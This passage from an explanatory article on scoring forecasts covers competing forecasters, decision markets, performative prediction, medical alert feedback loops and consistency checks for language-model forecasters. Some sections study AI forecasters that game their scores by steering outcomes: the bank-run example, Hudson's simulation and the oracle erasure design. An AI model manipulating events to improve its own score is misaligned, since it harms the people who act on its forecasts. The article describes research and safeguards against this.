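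Suppose both forecasters give A a 5% chance, so the ministry adopts B. One of them could do better by giving A its true 60%. If the ministry uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each programme, it will then adopt A. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.24 and the other's is 0.54, so honesty gains about 0.30. A forecaster who exaggerates B's chances to 70% gets B adopted but loses 0.36 on average to an honest rival. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can improve its score by changing its answer alone, the ministry adopts the best programme and both forecasts for it are true. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score can guarantee this.

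The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which is rare in practice. Suppose only one does, and its rival wrongly gives A a 50% chance and B a 55% chance. If the informed forecaster is honest, the ministry adopts A, and the forecaster gains only 0.01 because its rival is nearly right about A. If it instead matches its rival's 50% forecast for A, the ministry adopts B, about which the rival is badly wrong, and the gain is 0.20. The informed forecaster therefore has a reason to misreport A so that the ministry adopts the option its rival is most wrong about. Hudson considers the assumption less of a concern when both forecasters are parts of one AI model, but leaves a proof for forecasters with different information to future work.

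Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the forecasting model for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results levelled off at a lower level. Training the model against a copy of itself prevented this, and also removed the behaviour from models that had already learned it. The experiment shows that the method can work when a model has an incentive to steer decisions, but it didn't test how often ordinary training would create that incentive.

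### Scoring the error without the uncertainty

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the term q(1 − q), which makes unpredictable actions expensive, and scoring only the squared error (p − q)². The ministry doesn't know q, but it can estimate the squared error if it adopts the same programme in several similar towns. For a programme adopted in n towns, with success in a share s of them, the estimate is

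(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction allows for chance, because the share of successes will rarely equal q exactly even when the forecast is perfect. If the ministry adopts A in 20 towns and it succeeds in 12, a forecast of 60% scores −0.013 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.29. A single score can be slightly negative, but the average over many repetitions is the true squared error.

Under this scoring rule, the forecaster who gives A a 5% chance in order to get B adopted has an expected score of zero, the same as an honest forecaster, so lying no longer helps but isn't penalized either. If the ministry also sometimes chooses A at random, lying makes the expected score worse, and unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, the ministry needn't know the exact probability that it would choose A. But the method requires at least two comparable results for each action taken, so it can't be used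 for decisions that a government faces only once.

### Markets that advise on decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which produce a conditional forecast for each action. The organizer opens one market per action, adopts the action with the best prices, and cancels all bets on the others. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager is hiring one of two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B 80%, but a trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%.

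A trader who honestly raised A's price to 70% would earn nothing, because the manager would hire B and cancel the bets on A. The trader can instead push B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A and cancels the false bets on B, and the trader can expect a profit on A. Other traders can correct B's price if they have time, so this works best just before the market closes. The inverse weights remove this incentive for a trader who makes only one prediction. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the weights stop a trader who returns several times from misleading the others early and profiting from their mistakes later.

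Even if every trader is honest, a conditional price estimates how often an outcome follows when people take an action, which may differ from what the action causes. Suppose a government consults a decision market about a lockdown but also has private hospital data on whether an epidemic is severe or mild. In a severe epidemic, the chance of many deaths is 90% without a lockdown and 60% with one. In a mild epidemic, the figures are 20% and 10%. Suppose also that traders expect the government to order a lockdown if its data show a severe epidemic and not otherwise. The market will then price many deaths at 60% with a lockdown and 20% without one, even though a lockdown lowers the risk in both kinds of epidemic.

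A reader of these prices could conclude that lockdowns kill people, although in this example lockdowns reduce the chance of many deaths in both kinds of epidemic. A lockdown would be a sign that the government had seen bad news, and traders who ignored this would lose money. Better scoring can't correct the prices, because they are already accurate estimates of the chance of many deaths given each decision.

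Boeken and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that nothing influences both the action and the outcome. Chen and colleagues avoid it in their model because the decision depends only on the final forecasts and on chance. Governments and companies rarely decide that way, but they could decide by lottery in a small share of cases and cancel the bets in all the others. The choice of action would then give no information about the epidemic. The prices would be 35% with a lockdown and 55% without one, and the difference would correctly show the lockdown's average effect.

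### Steering towards a predictable outcome

A forecaster that gives only one probability can also gain by influencing events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the published probability p, and the actual probability of a run becomes

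f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct if published. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the 10% forecast, which will probably save the bank, scores the same as the 90% forecast, which will probably ruin it. But the best score comes from an inaccurate forecast. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6%, and the expected penalty is 0.054. An AI optimizing only for its Brier score would therefore make a run very likely.

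For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, a little calculus gives the size of the distortion. If the best-scoring forecast is between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the rate at which the actual probability changes with the forecast. The forecast is accurate only if it has no influence at that point or equals 50%. If the actual probability rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the forecast, and the best-scoring forecast is 90%, the event will happen only 82% of the time. In the earlier flood example, where precautions increased smoothly with the forecast, the correct forecast was close to 50% and the distortion is small. The correct forecast was 46.5%, and the best-scoring one is 47.5%.

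Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one correct forecast in which an incorrect one scores better. They show that under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly correct unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a score that makes the error as small as they like if there is a limit to how strongly the forecast influences the event, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives another fix for yes-or-no questions, in a model that also includes audits.

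Whether an AI forecaster would behave like this depends on how its developers train it. A model trained only on past events gets no reward for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures, including repeated retraining on new outcomes, lead to forecasts that are correct or nearly correct once published. Hudson lists ways a forecaster might still come to steer events. It might compare possible answers by the score it expects from each, or developers might keep whichever versions scored best in use. A model trained on past events might also behave differently once it can recognize that its answers have effects. These are reasons to check how developers reward a forecaster, but not evidence that existing AI forecasters steer events.

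### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose giving the forecaster no reward whenever people see its forecast. Their design is for an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. With a small probability, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score. Without an erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

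The oracle is therefore rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it gets the best expected score by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. For a warning, this is the untreated risk, provided that nobody else gives the same warning. If a town reads a flood forecast of 80% and takes precautions, it will flood less often than that, but this doesn't reduce the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no reason to lower its forecast. This suits warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks an AI about future dangers wants self-defeating predictions.

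Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 20 if nobody saw a prediction, the trained network predicts 20, and publishing that figure raises the profit to 26. A published prediction would be correct only if it were 35. The design thus suits someone who wants to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but not an investor who wants to know the profit after everyone has read the forecast.

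An erasure is a kind of holdout, so somebody has to go without a warning in the cases used for scoring. If the device hides one answer in 100, then 1,000 scored answers require 100,000 questions. Someone must also take the action the question asks about while the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which helps only if doctors test the treatment without seeing the answer. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

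The guarantee against manipulation assumes that the oracle pursues only its reward and can't tamper with the automatic scoring. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to confirm that, under these assumptions, the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people read its answer, because nothing in that world affects its reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model that the AI uses for planning. No real warning then has to go unread, but there are also no outcomes of unread warnings to check the AI's model against.

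## What do models and people learn when warnings change the outcome?

Developers often train the next version of a warning system on outcomes recorded while the previous version was in use. If people acted on the earlier warnings, the new version learns from outcomes that their actions changed. Doctors, officials and the public use the same altered outcomes to decide whether to trust the next warning.

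### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that other patients may not get care so quickly.

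The program's predictions were right for asthma patients who received intensive care, but hospitals needed to know what would happen to these patients without that care. A hospital that followed the predictions might have sent them home. Doctors had recognized the danger without a computer warning, and their response was enough to keep the program from detecting it.

Testing the program on other patients from the same records would not have exposed the mistake. Caruana and colleagues later trained new models on 9,847 patients from one of the project's data sets and tested them on another 4,352. The asthma patients in the test group had presumably received the same extra care, so a model that treated asthma as protective would predict their deaths better than one that treated it as dangerous. The most accurate new model, with an AUC of 0.857, had learned that asthma lowers risk.

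The original project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each characteristic. The researchers knew ways to correct the networks' mistake about asthma, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but let them find the weight for asthma and change it.

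Caruana and colleagues' newer models show the effect of each characteristic as a graph, which an expert can delete or redraw. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspect that early or aggressive care explains this too. Somebody must notice that a pattern is implausible before an expert can correct it, which is easier for asthma than for an unusual combination of laboratory results. The expert also has to guess how large the correction should be, because the data don't show how many asthma patients would have died at home. Deleting asthma from the data may not be enough, because a model could partly infer it from wheezing, which the records also list.

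### An alarm retrained on its own results

A warning system can create this problem for the model that replaces it. In the hospital example, 100 of every 1,000 patients have a 60% risk of deteriorating, and treatment cuts that risk to 15%. Suppose staff see an alert whenever the forecast is at least 30%, and developers retrain the model after each period using only that period's outcomes.

| Period | Forecast for the 100 patients | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate |
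|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | 15 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 60 |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | 15 |
| 4 | 15% | No | 60 |

After the first period, the model learns that such patients have a 15% risk. Alerts for them stop, nobody treats them, and more of them deteriorate. The next version learns that the risk is 60%, and the cycle repeats. On average, 37.5 of these patients deteriorate in each period, compared with 15 if the hospital had kept the original model.

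The usual comparison, which scores both versions on outcomes from the first period, would favour the harmful update. On those outcomes, the new version has a Brier score of 0.030, against 0.051 for the original, and is perfectly calibrated. It fails only when the hospital starts using it, because its lower forecasts lead the hospital to withhold the treatment that made them correct.

The alternation happens only if the alert threshold is above 15% and no higher than 60%. With a threshold of 10%, the retrained model would still issue alerts at a forecast of 15%, and the patients would still get treatment. Training on all past periods instead of the latest one makes the swings smaller but doesn't solve the problem. If the record starts with a silent period, the average event rate falls from 60% towards the 30% threshold while the alerts continue, then stays close to it, with alerts in about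 two periods out of three. On average, about 30 of the 100 patients then deteriorate each period, twice as many as with the original model.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this process for responses that change smoothly with the forecast. The analysis assumes that a higher forecast leads to more intervention and therefore to a lower risk, and that each new model learns the risk that resulted from the last one's forecasts. Under these assumptions, retraining leaves exactly one forecast unchanged. If the risk responds weakly enough to forecasts near that value, the forecasts settle there, as the flood forecasts settled at 47%. If the response is stronger, the forecasts end up alternating between a high value and a low one. The paper's proof doesn't cover the hospital's sudden threshold, but that threshold produces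 the same kind of alternation.

Liley and colleagues also give an example in which developers' methods improve from one version to the next, but the model's measured performance gets worse once people act on its predictions. A hospital that saw this might reject a better model. Even when the forecasts stop changing with further retraining, they don't generally lead to as few events as possible with the available resources.

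### Stable models and good models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give names to two goals that developers might have for a model that influences its own data. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest prediction error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data which that other model's use would produce. In symbols, let D(θ) be the data that result from using a model with settings θ, and let L(θ′, D(θ)) be the average error of a model with settings θ′ on those data. Then

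stable: θ minimizes L(θ′, D(θ)) over all θ′, with the data held fixed

optimal: θ minimizes L(θ, D(θ)), with the data changing along with the model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the forecast. A model trained before anyone publishes forecasts predicts 70%, and publishing this raises the chance to 74%. Retraining gives forecasts of 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, which is correct and therefore stable. Its expected Brier score is 0.188. The performatively optimal forecast is 83%. It is wrong, because heads then comes up only 77% of the time, but its expected score is better, at 0.183. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, and that gain outweighs the loss of accuracy, as in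 the newspaper's forecast of a bank run.

Retraining provably converges to a stable model if three conditions hold. Small changes in the model must cause sufficiently small changes in the data, and the error that training minimizes must vary smoothly with the model's settings and curve upwards strongly around its minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The hospital alarm breaks the first condition, because lowering a forecast from 31% to 29% takes treatment away from everyone in the group. Stable and optimal models are close together when the data change little enough in response to the model, but in general a model can be either one without being the other.

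Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can collect the data that a model produces and see whether retraining on that data changes the model. To confirm that the model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data it would itself produce.

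Neither goal accounts for whether patients do well. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that helps a hospital decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model forecasts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After five years of such decisions, developers retrain the model, and the forecast for these patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved by then, but the hospital can't discover this because it no longer offers it to these patients.

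The forecast of 0% is both stable and performatively optimal. If none of these patients survives without ECMO, the forecast has a Brier score of 0, the best possible. Suppose improved equipment would now save 40% of them. If a model correctly forecast 40%, the patients would get the treatment, but the model's expected Brier score would be 0.24. Choosing a model by its prediction error would therefore favour the one under which every patient dies.

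Stricter accuracy tests wouldn't solve this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can influence outcomes and still produce forecasts that no practical computation could distinguish from the true probabilities.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest precaution is to record what people did after each forecast. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely and the predicted events become rare, the model may look inaccurate because it succeeded in preventing them.

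If staff treat every patient who has an alert, however, treatment records can't show what would have happened to those patients without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that forecast the outcome under each treatment, ideally developed with data from randomized trials. Developers who use ordinary records must make the same assumptions that Keogh and van Geloven's weighting method requires.

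A holdout can be used for training as well as testing. Liley and colleagues suggest calculating no scores for a set of people in each period and fitting the next model to their outcomes. If the hospital hid ten of its 100 alerts, it could train on those ten patients and the 900 without alerts, counting each of the ten as ten patients. But ten cases could hardly show which of the 100 were in most danger, so retraining can require more hidden alerts than checking the average risk. Caruana and colleagues consider it usually unethical to change or randomize patients' care just to collect better data.

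Developers can also train every new version to predict the untreated risk. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, in one setting, such a model stays nearly the same when developers retrain it with a method that estimates the untreated risk. The model doesn't have the lowest error on recorded outcomes, so a hospital that takes this approach can't choose models by that error.

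Never updating the first model would avoid the loop, but patients and treatments change. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore list regular updating as one remedy, though they warn that careless updates can introduce new biases. Liley and colleagues go further and criticize a 2019 US Food and Drug Administration proposal to let developers update medical models if they monitor performance. In the hospital example, the update that stops the alerts would pass ordinary monitoring.

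Liley and colleagues also propose adding each new model to the old ones instead of replacing them. The hospital would keep acting on the original 60% forecasts, and the new forecast of 15% would describe the risk remaining after treatment. Staff could use it to decide who needs further care. But the interventions accumulate and may become unaffordable, and in some simulations the forecasts varied chaotically. This proposal wasn't part of the peer-reviewed version of the paper.

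### Success that proves little

People can also take the results of their own actions as evidence that they judged well. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) asked why people stay confident in their judgement when research has often found it poor, with some clinical predictions no better than chance. In their model, confidence depends on how often people receive positive and negative feedback and how important that feedback is.

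An employer can accumulate positive feedback on its hiring decisions without any skill at selecting people. Suppose it accepts 100 of 200 applicants in a way unrelated to their ability. Half of all applicants would do well without help, and training enables 60% of the rest to do well. Of the 100 people hired, 80 do well, 50 of whom would have done so anyway and 30 because of the training. The employer concludes that it selected well, because it never sees that the 100 rejected applicants would have done just as well with the same training.

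The employer could test the selection by hiring a few of the applicants it would normally reject. People seldom look for such evidence. In experiments cited by Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), people tended not to seek information that could prove their hypotheses wrong. A doctor who treats every patient flagged by an alert has a similar problem. When most of the patients recover, both the alert and the treatment seem to have been right, although many patients might have recovered anyway.

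### Filling in the missing outcomes

Experiments on judgement have found that seeing the results of only some decisions harms people's learning less than one might expect. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist found that learning a simple decision task from this selective feedback didn't impair people's performance. The participants partly reconstructed their experience from their general knowledge of the task, rather than only recording the outcomes they had seen.

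*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three further experiments that support a more specific explanation, which is that when people don't learn an outcome, they store the one they think most likely. Someone who rejects an applicant they expect to fail will remember the case much as if the applicant had failed.

An experiment with success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% gave less reassuring results. Participants did best when they saw every outcome, though the advantage was small after 300 trials. Those who saw outcomes only after a positive decision generally made fewer positive decisions, except when the success rate was 20%. Simulations suggested that overconfidence might explain the results.

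People can be overconfident and still make good decisions. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least an even chance of success, and rejected applicants would succeed 40% of the time. If the employer assumes that each of them would have failed, it remembers a success rate of 0%. The employer is far too sure about these applicants but still right to reject them, so its performance doesn't suffer. But if their true success rate is 60% and the employer starts by believing it is 40%, the same habit pushes its estimate further from the truth, and it keeps rejecting people it should hire.

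People who fill in the outcome that a warning may have prevented can make opposite errors. Suppose two nurses treat the same patients after alerts, and each patient has a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment. One nurse thinks most of them would have deteriorated untreated, and the other thinks most would have been fine. If each nurse assumes the outcome they consider more likely for every patient who recovers, the first will come to believe that the alerts are nearly always right, and the second that they are nearly always false. This example extends the experiments' explanation beyond the simple tasks they tested, and trained staff may reason more carefully.

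### Avoiding what once went badly

A bad result can stop people from collecting the evidence that would change their minds. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

The effect can be large even when people follow a seemingly sensible rule. If many managers try a programme that succeeds 60% of the time, and each drops it as soon as failures outnumber successes, two thirds of them (0.4/0.6) will eventually abandon a programme that works more often than not. If it succeeded only 40% of the time, they would all eventually drop it. Managers who are too optimistic therefore continue and learn from more results, while those who are too pessimistic stop before they see results that could correct them.

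People learn more about whether a warning of danger was right when they ignore it than when they act on it. A town that ignores a flood warning finds out whether it would have flooded, but a town that closes its floodgates may not. People can therefore go on trusting unreliable warnings for as long as they act on them, while those who wrongly ignore a warning may discover their mistake through a disaster.

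If disasters are rare, however, people can go on neglecting warnings for a long time. Suppose people ignore a certain type of warning and harm follows 5% of the time. Someone who judges by the last five warnings has a 77% chance of having seen no harm. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, report that people who learn from repeated decisions tend to give rare events too little weight. Researchers disagree about the cause. Studies of overall choice rates suggest that people rely on small samples of their experience, while studies of individual decisions suggest that a sizeable minority of people are strongly short-sighted. In either case, people who ignore many warnings without harm can become careless about a danger that hasn't changed.

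### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

People can mistake a successful warning for a false alarm. In the hospital example, a nurse who counted every alert for a patient who stayed well as a false alarm would put the false-alarm rate at 85%, although only 40% of the patients with alerts would have stayed well without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such apparent errors could undermine clinicians' trust in a model that helps patients and discourage them from using it.

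If staff lose trust in the alerts and ignore some of them, more patients deteriorate and the alerts look more accurate. Suppose staff ignore half the alerts at random. Thirty of the 50 untreated patients then deteriorate, and so do seven or eight of the 50 treated ones. The share of alerts that come true rises from 15% to about 38%, which may persuade staff to take them seriously again. Their trust could swing back and forth like the retrained model's forecasts, or settle at a level where they act on only some of the alerts.

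Tornado warnings allow a cleaner test of how people respond to false alarms, because taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado from arriving. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that, after allowing for other differences, US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they would take protective action. Residents' estimates of the rate were also unrelated to the actual rate.

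Comparing deaths and injuries measures the outcomes that matter, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that the comparison missed, such as how easily people can reach a shelter. What people report in surveys may differ from what they do when a siren sounds. The findings give some reason to avoid needless warnings, but they don't show that people routinely start ignoring warnings after a few false alarms. They also don't show what happens in hospitals, where staff may receive many alerts a day and usually can't see which ones were false.

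### Which errors correct themselves?

Models and people tend to correct an error if acting on it produces outcomes that contradict it and someone records those outcomes. The table shows how this applies to the main cases.

| Mistaken belief | What people do | What happens to the belief |
|---|---|---|
| A danger is small, because treatment has been preventing it | Stop the alerts or ignore them | Harm corrects it, but it may return after the next retraining |
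| A rare danger is negligible | Ignore warnings | It can last until a disaster |
| A danger is large | Always take precautions | It lasts, unless other evidence shows that the danger is small |
| A treatment is useless for certain patients | Withhold it | It lasts, and their deaths seem to confirm it |
| A good applicant or programme is bad | Reject it | It lasts |
| A bad applicant or programme is good | Accept it | Failures correct it, unless training or extra help hides them |

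Models and people make different mistakes with the same evidence. A model trained on raw outcomes treats a prevented event as one that was never going to happen, so effective intervention consistently lowers its forecasts. Critics make the same error when they call a warning false because the precautions worked. A language model trained on resolved forecasting questions would learn this error from any question about a disaster that a warning had prevented. People can remember that they intervened, but they have to guess what would otherwise have happened, and their guesses tend to match what they already believed.

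Missing outcomes also affect people and models differently. People may assume that a rejected applicant would have failed, while a lender's model is usually trained without the loans that the lender refused. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality*, this omission can shrink a group's share of the training data with each round until the group disappears. The model will still produce a probability for the next applicant from that group, despite having no evidence about the group, unless its developers have programmed it to decline such cases.

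## Can a forecast be judged before its outcome is known?

An evaluator can look for faults in forecasts even when the outcome is years away or people's actions have altered it. Probabilities for related questions should be consistent, revisions should be unpredictable, and forecasters who have the same evidence should mostly agree. A system can also use its later forecasts to correct earlier ones before the outcome is known.

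### Probabilities that do not fit together

Suppose only two candidates can win an election, and a forecaster gives each of them a 60% chance. If it is willing to bet at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first candidate wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. The tickets cost $1.20 together and only one of them pays $1, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whoever wins. The Brier score penalizes the same fault. The two forecasts have a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whoever wins, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 50% for each candidate. But neither result shows which of the two forecasts was wrong, or whether both were.

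Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the sure loss into a measurement. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, that profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

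The guaranteed profit is zero when the two forecasts, p and q, add up to 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the threshold for a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by 10 percentage points, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057 because errors near 0% and 100% lose more money in this market.

Forecasters built on eight language models were tested against ten consistency rules. For example, two wordings of the same question should get the same probability, and if one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, failed on 58% of the pairs made from a question on a forecasting platform and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

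Some of these failures predicted inaccuracy well. One rule says that the chance of a first event, multiplied by the chance of a second event if the first happens, should equal the chance of both. Across forecasters, the size of violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and at 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

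Combining all ten rules gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier scores, compared with 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The combined consistency test therefore predicted forecasting skill only slightly better than MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting. The rule with the 0.92 correlation did much better, but its advantage may shrink with new forecasters because it was the best of ten on a small group. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can use them to compare models' consistency now and later find out whether the more consistent models were more accurate.

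### Making forecasts consistent

Even if inconsistency goes with inaccuracy, reducing it may not make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent by generating related questions and adjusting the answers until no trader could profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy. They note that a forecaster could satisfy several of the rules by answering 50% to everything.

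In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) explain why adjusting inconsistent forecasts is difficult. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, and the smallest change that fixes this is to make both 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it less accurate.

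Their remedy is to look at the reasons behind each forecast. For every question on ForecastBench, a language model wrote several related ones, and GPT-5.1 researched and answered each separately. The probabilities GPT-5.1 gave for an event and its opposite added up to a total that missed 100% by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared gap). A smaller model then read all the related answers, together with GPT-5.1's reasons, and revised the probabilities. The researchers had trained this model to reduce the Brier score and the inconsistencies while staying close to the original forecasts.

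On 1,587 later questions, the method improved the average Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares it with variants and simpler methods. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative figures are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Failures to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method, trained without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
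| Full method, without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, asked to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The penalty for inconsistency made the forecasts fit together better but had no measurable effect on accuracy. Most of the improvement depended on reading the reasons. Perfectly consistent forecasts were slightly more accurate in one row and less accurate in another. Consistency is a poor substitute for a Brier score, but it is still useful to someone making a decision, since contradictory probabilities can support opposite actions.

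### How much should a forecast move?

A forecaster that expects to raise a probability tomorrow already has a reason to raise it today. Its revisions can be large, but it should not expect them to raise or lower the probability on average. Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a martingale.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that this also limits how much a rational forecaster's probabilities should move. Let πₜ be the probability at time t. Its uncertainty is πₜ(1 − πₜ), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions. From a starting time 0 to a later time T,

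E[Σ(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²] = E[π₀(1 − π₀) − π_T(1 − π_T)],

where E means the expected value. In words, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a single revision, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁). The forecaster knows the first factor before the revision, and the second has an expected value of zero because the revision is unpredictable, so the whole product averages zero.

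An earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, then becomes 50% after a head or 0% after a tail. If the first toss is a head, the total movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16, whatever the result of the second toss. If the first toss is a tail, the total movement is 0.25² = 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

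The evaluator doesn't have to wait for the outcome, because T can be any date before the question resolves. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a woman who puts the probability of a Republican victory at 35%, then 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her movement is 0.21, but her uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. She might be overreacting to news, or the news might have been surprising. A single sequence is seldom enough to decide. With a starting probability of 50%, the simplest version of the test rejects rationality only if movement exceeds 5, which is twenty times its expected value by the time the question resolves. Evaluators therefore average over many questions.

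Augenblick and Rabin made this comparison for more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the movement in their forecasts was 20% greater than their reduction in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. For prices of sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, the two measures were nearly equal once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

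Too much movement means that probabilities tend to drift back towards 50% after moving away from it. The test can miss other faults. It can't detect a forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75%, because the first factor in the product is zero at 50%. Averaging can also hide errors that offset each other, such as reacting too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) therefore proposes checking whether excess movement varies with the strength of the evidence. A forecaster who never revises a probability also passes the test until the outcome is known, because both movement and uncertainty reduction are zero.

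### Do language models revise rationally?

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for predictable revisions within a model's reasoning. A second model estimates from the reasoning how confident the first was at each stage. The paper then measures how far the starting belief predicts the next change. The slope of this relationship should be zero. A positive slope, which the paper calls entrenchment, means that higher beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones.

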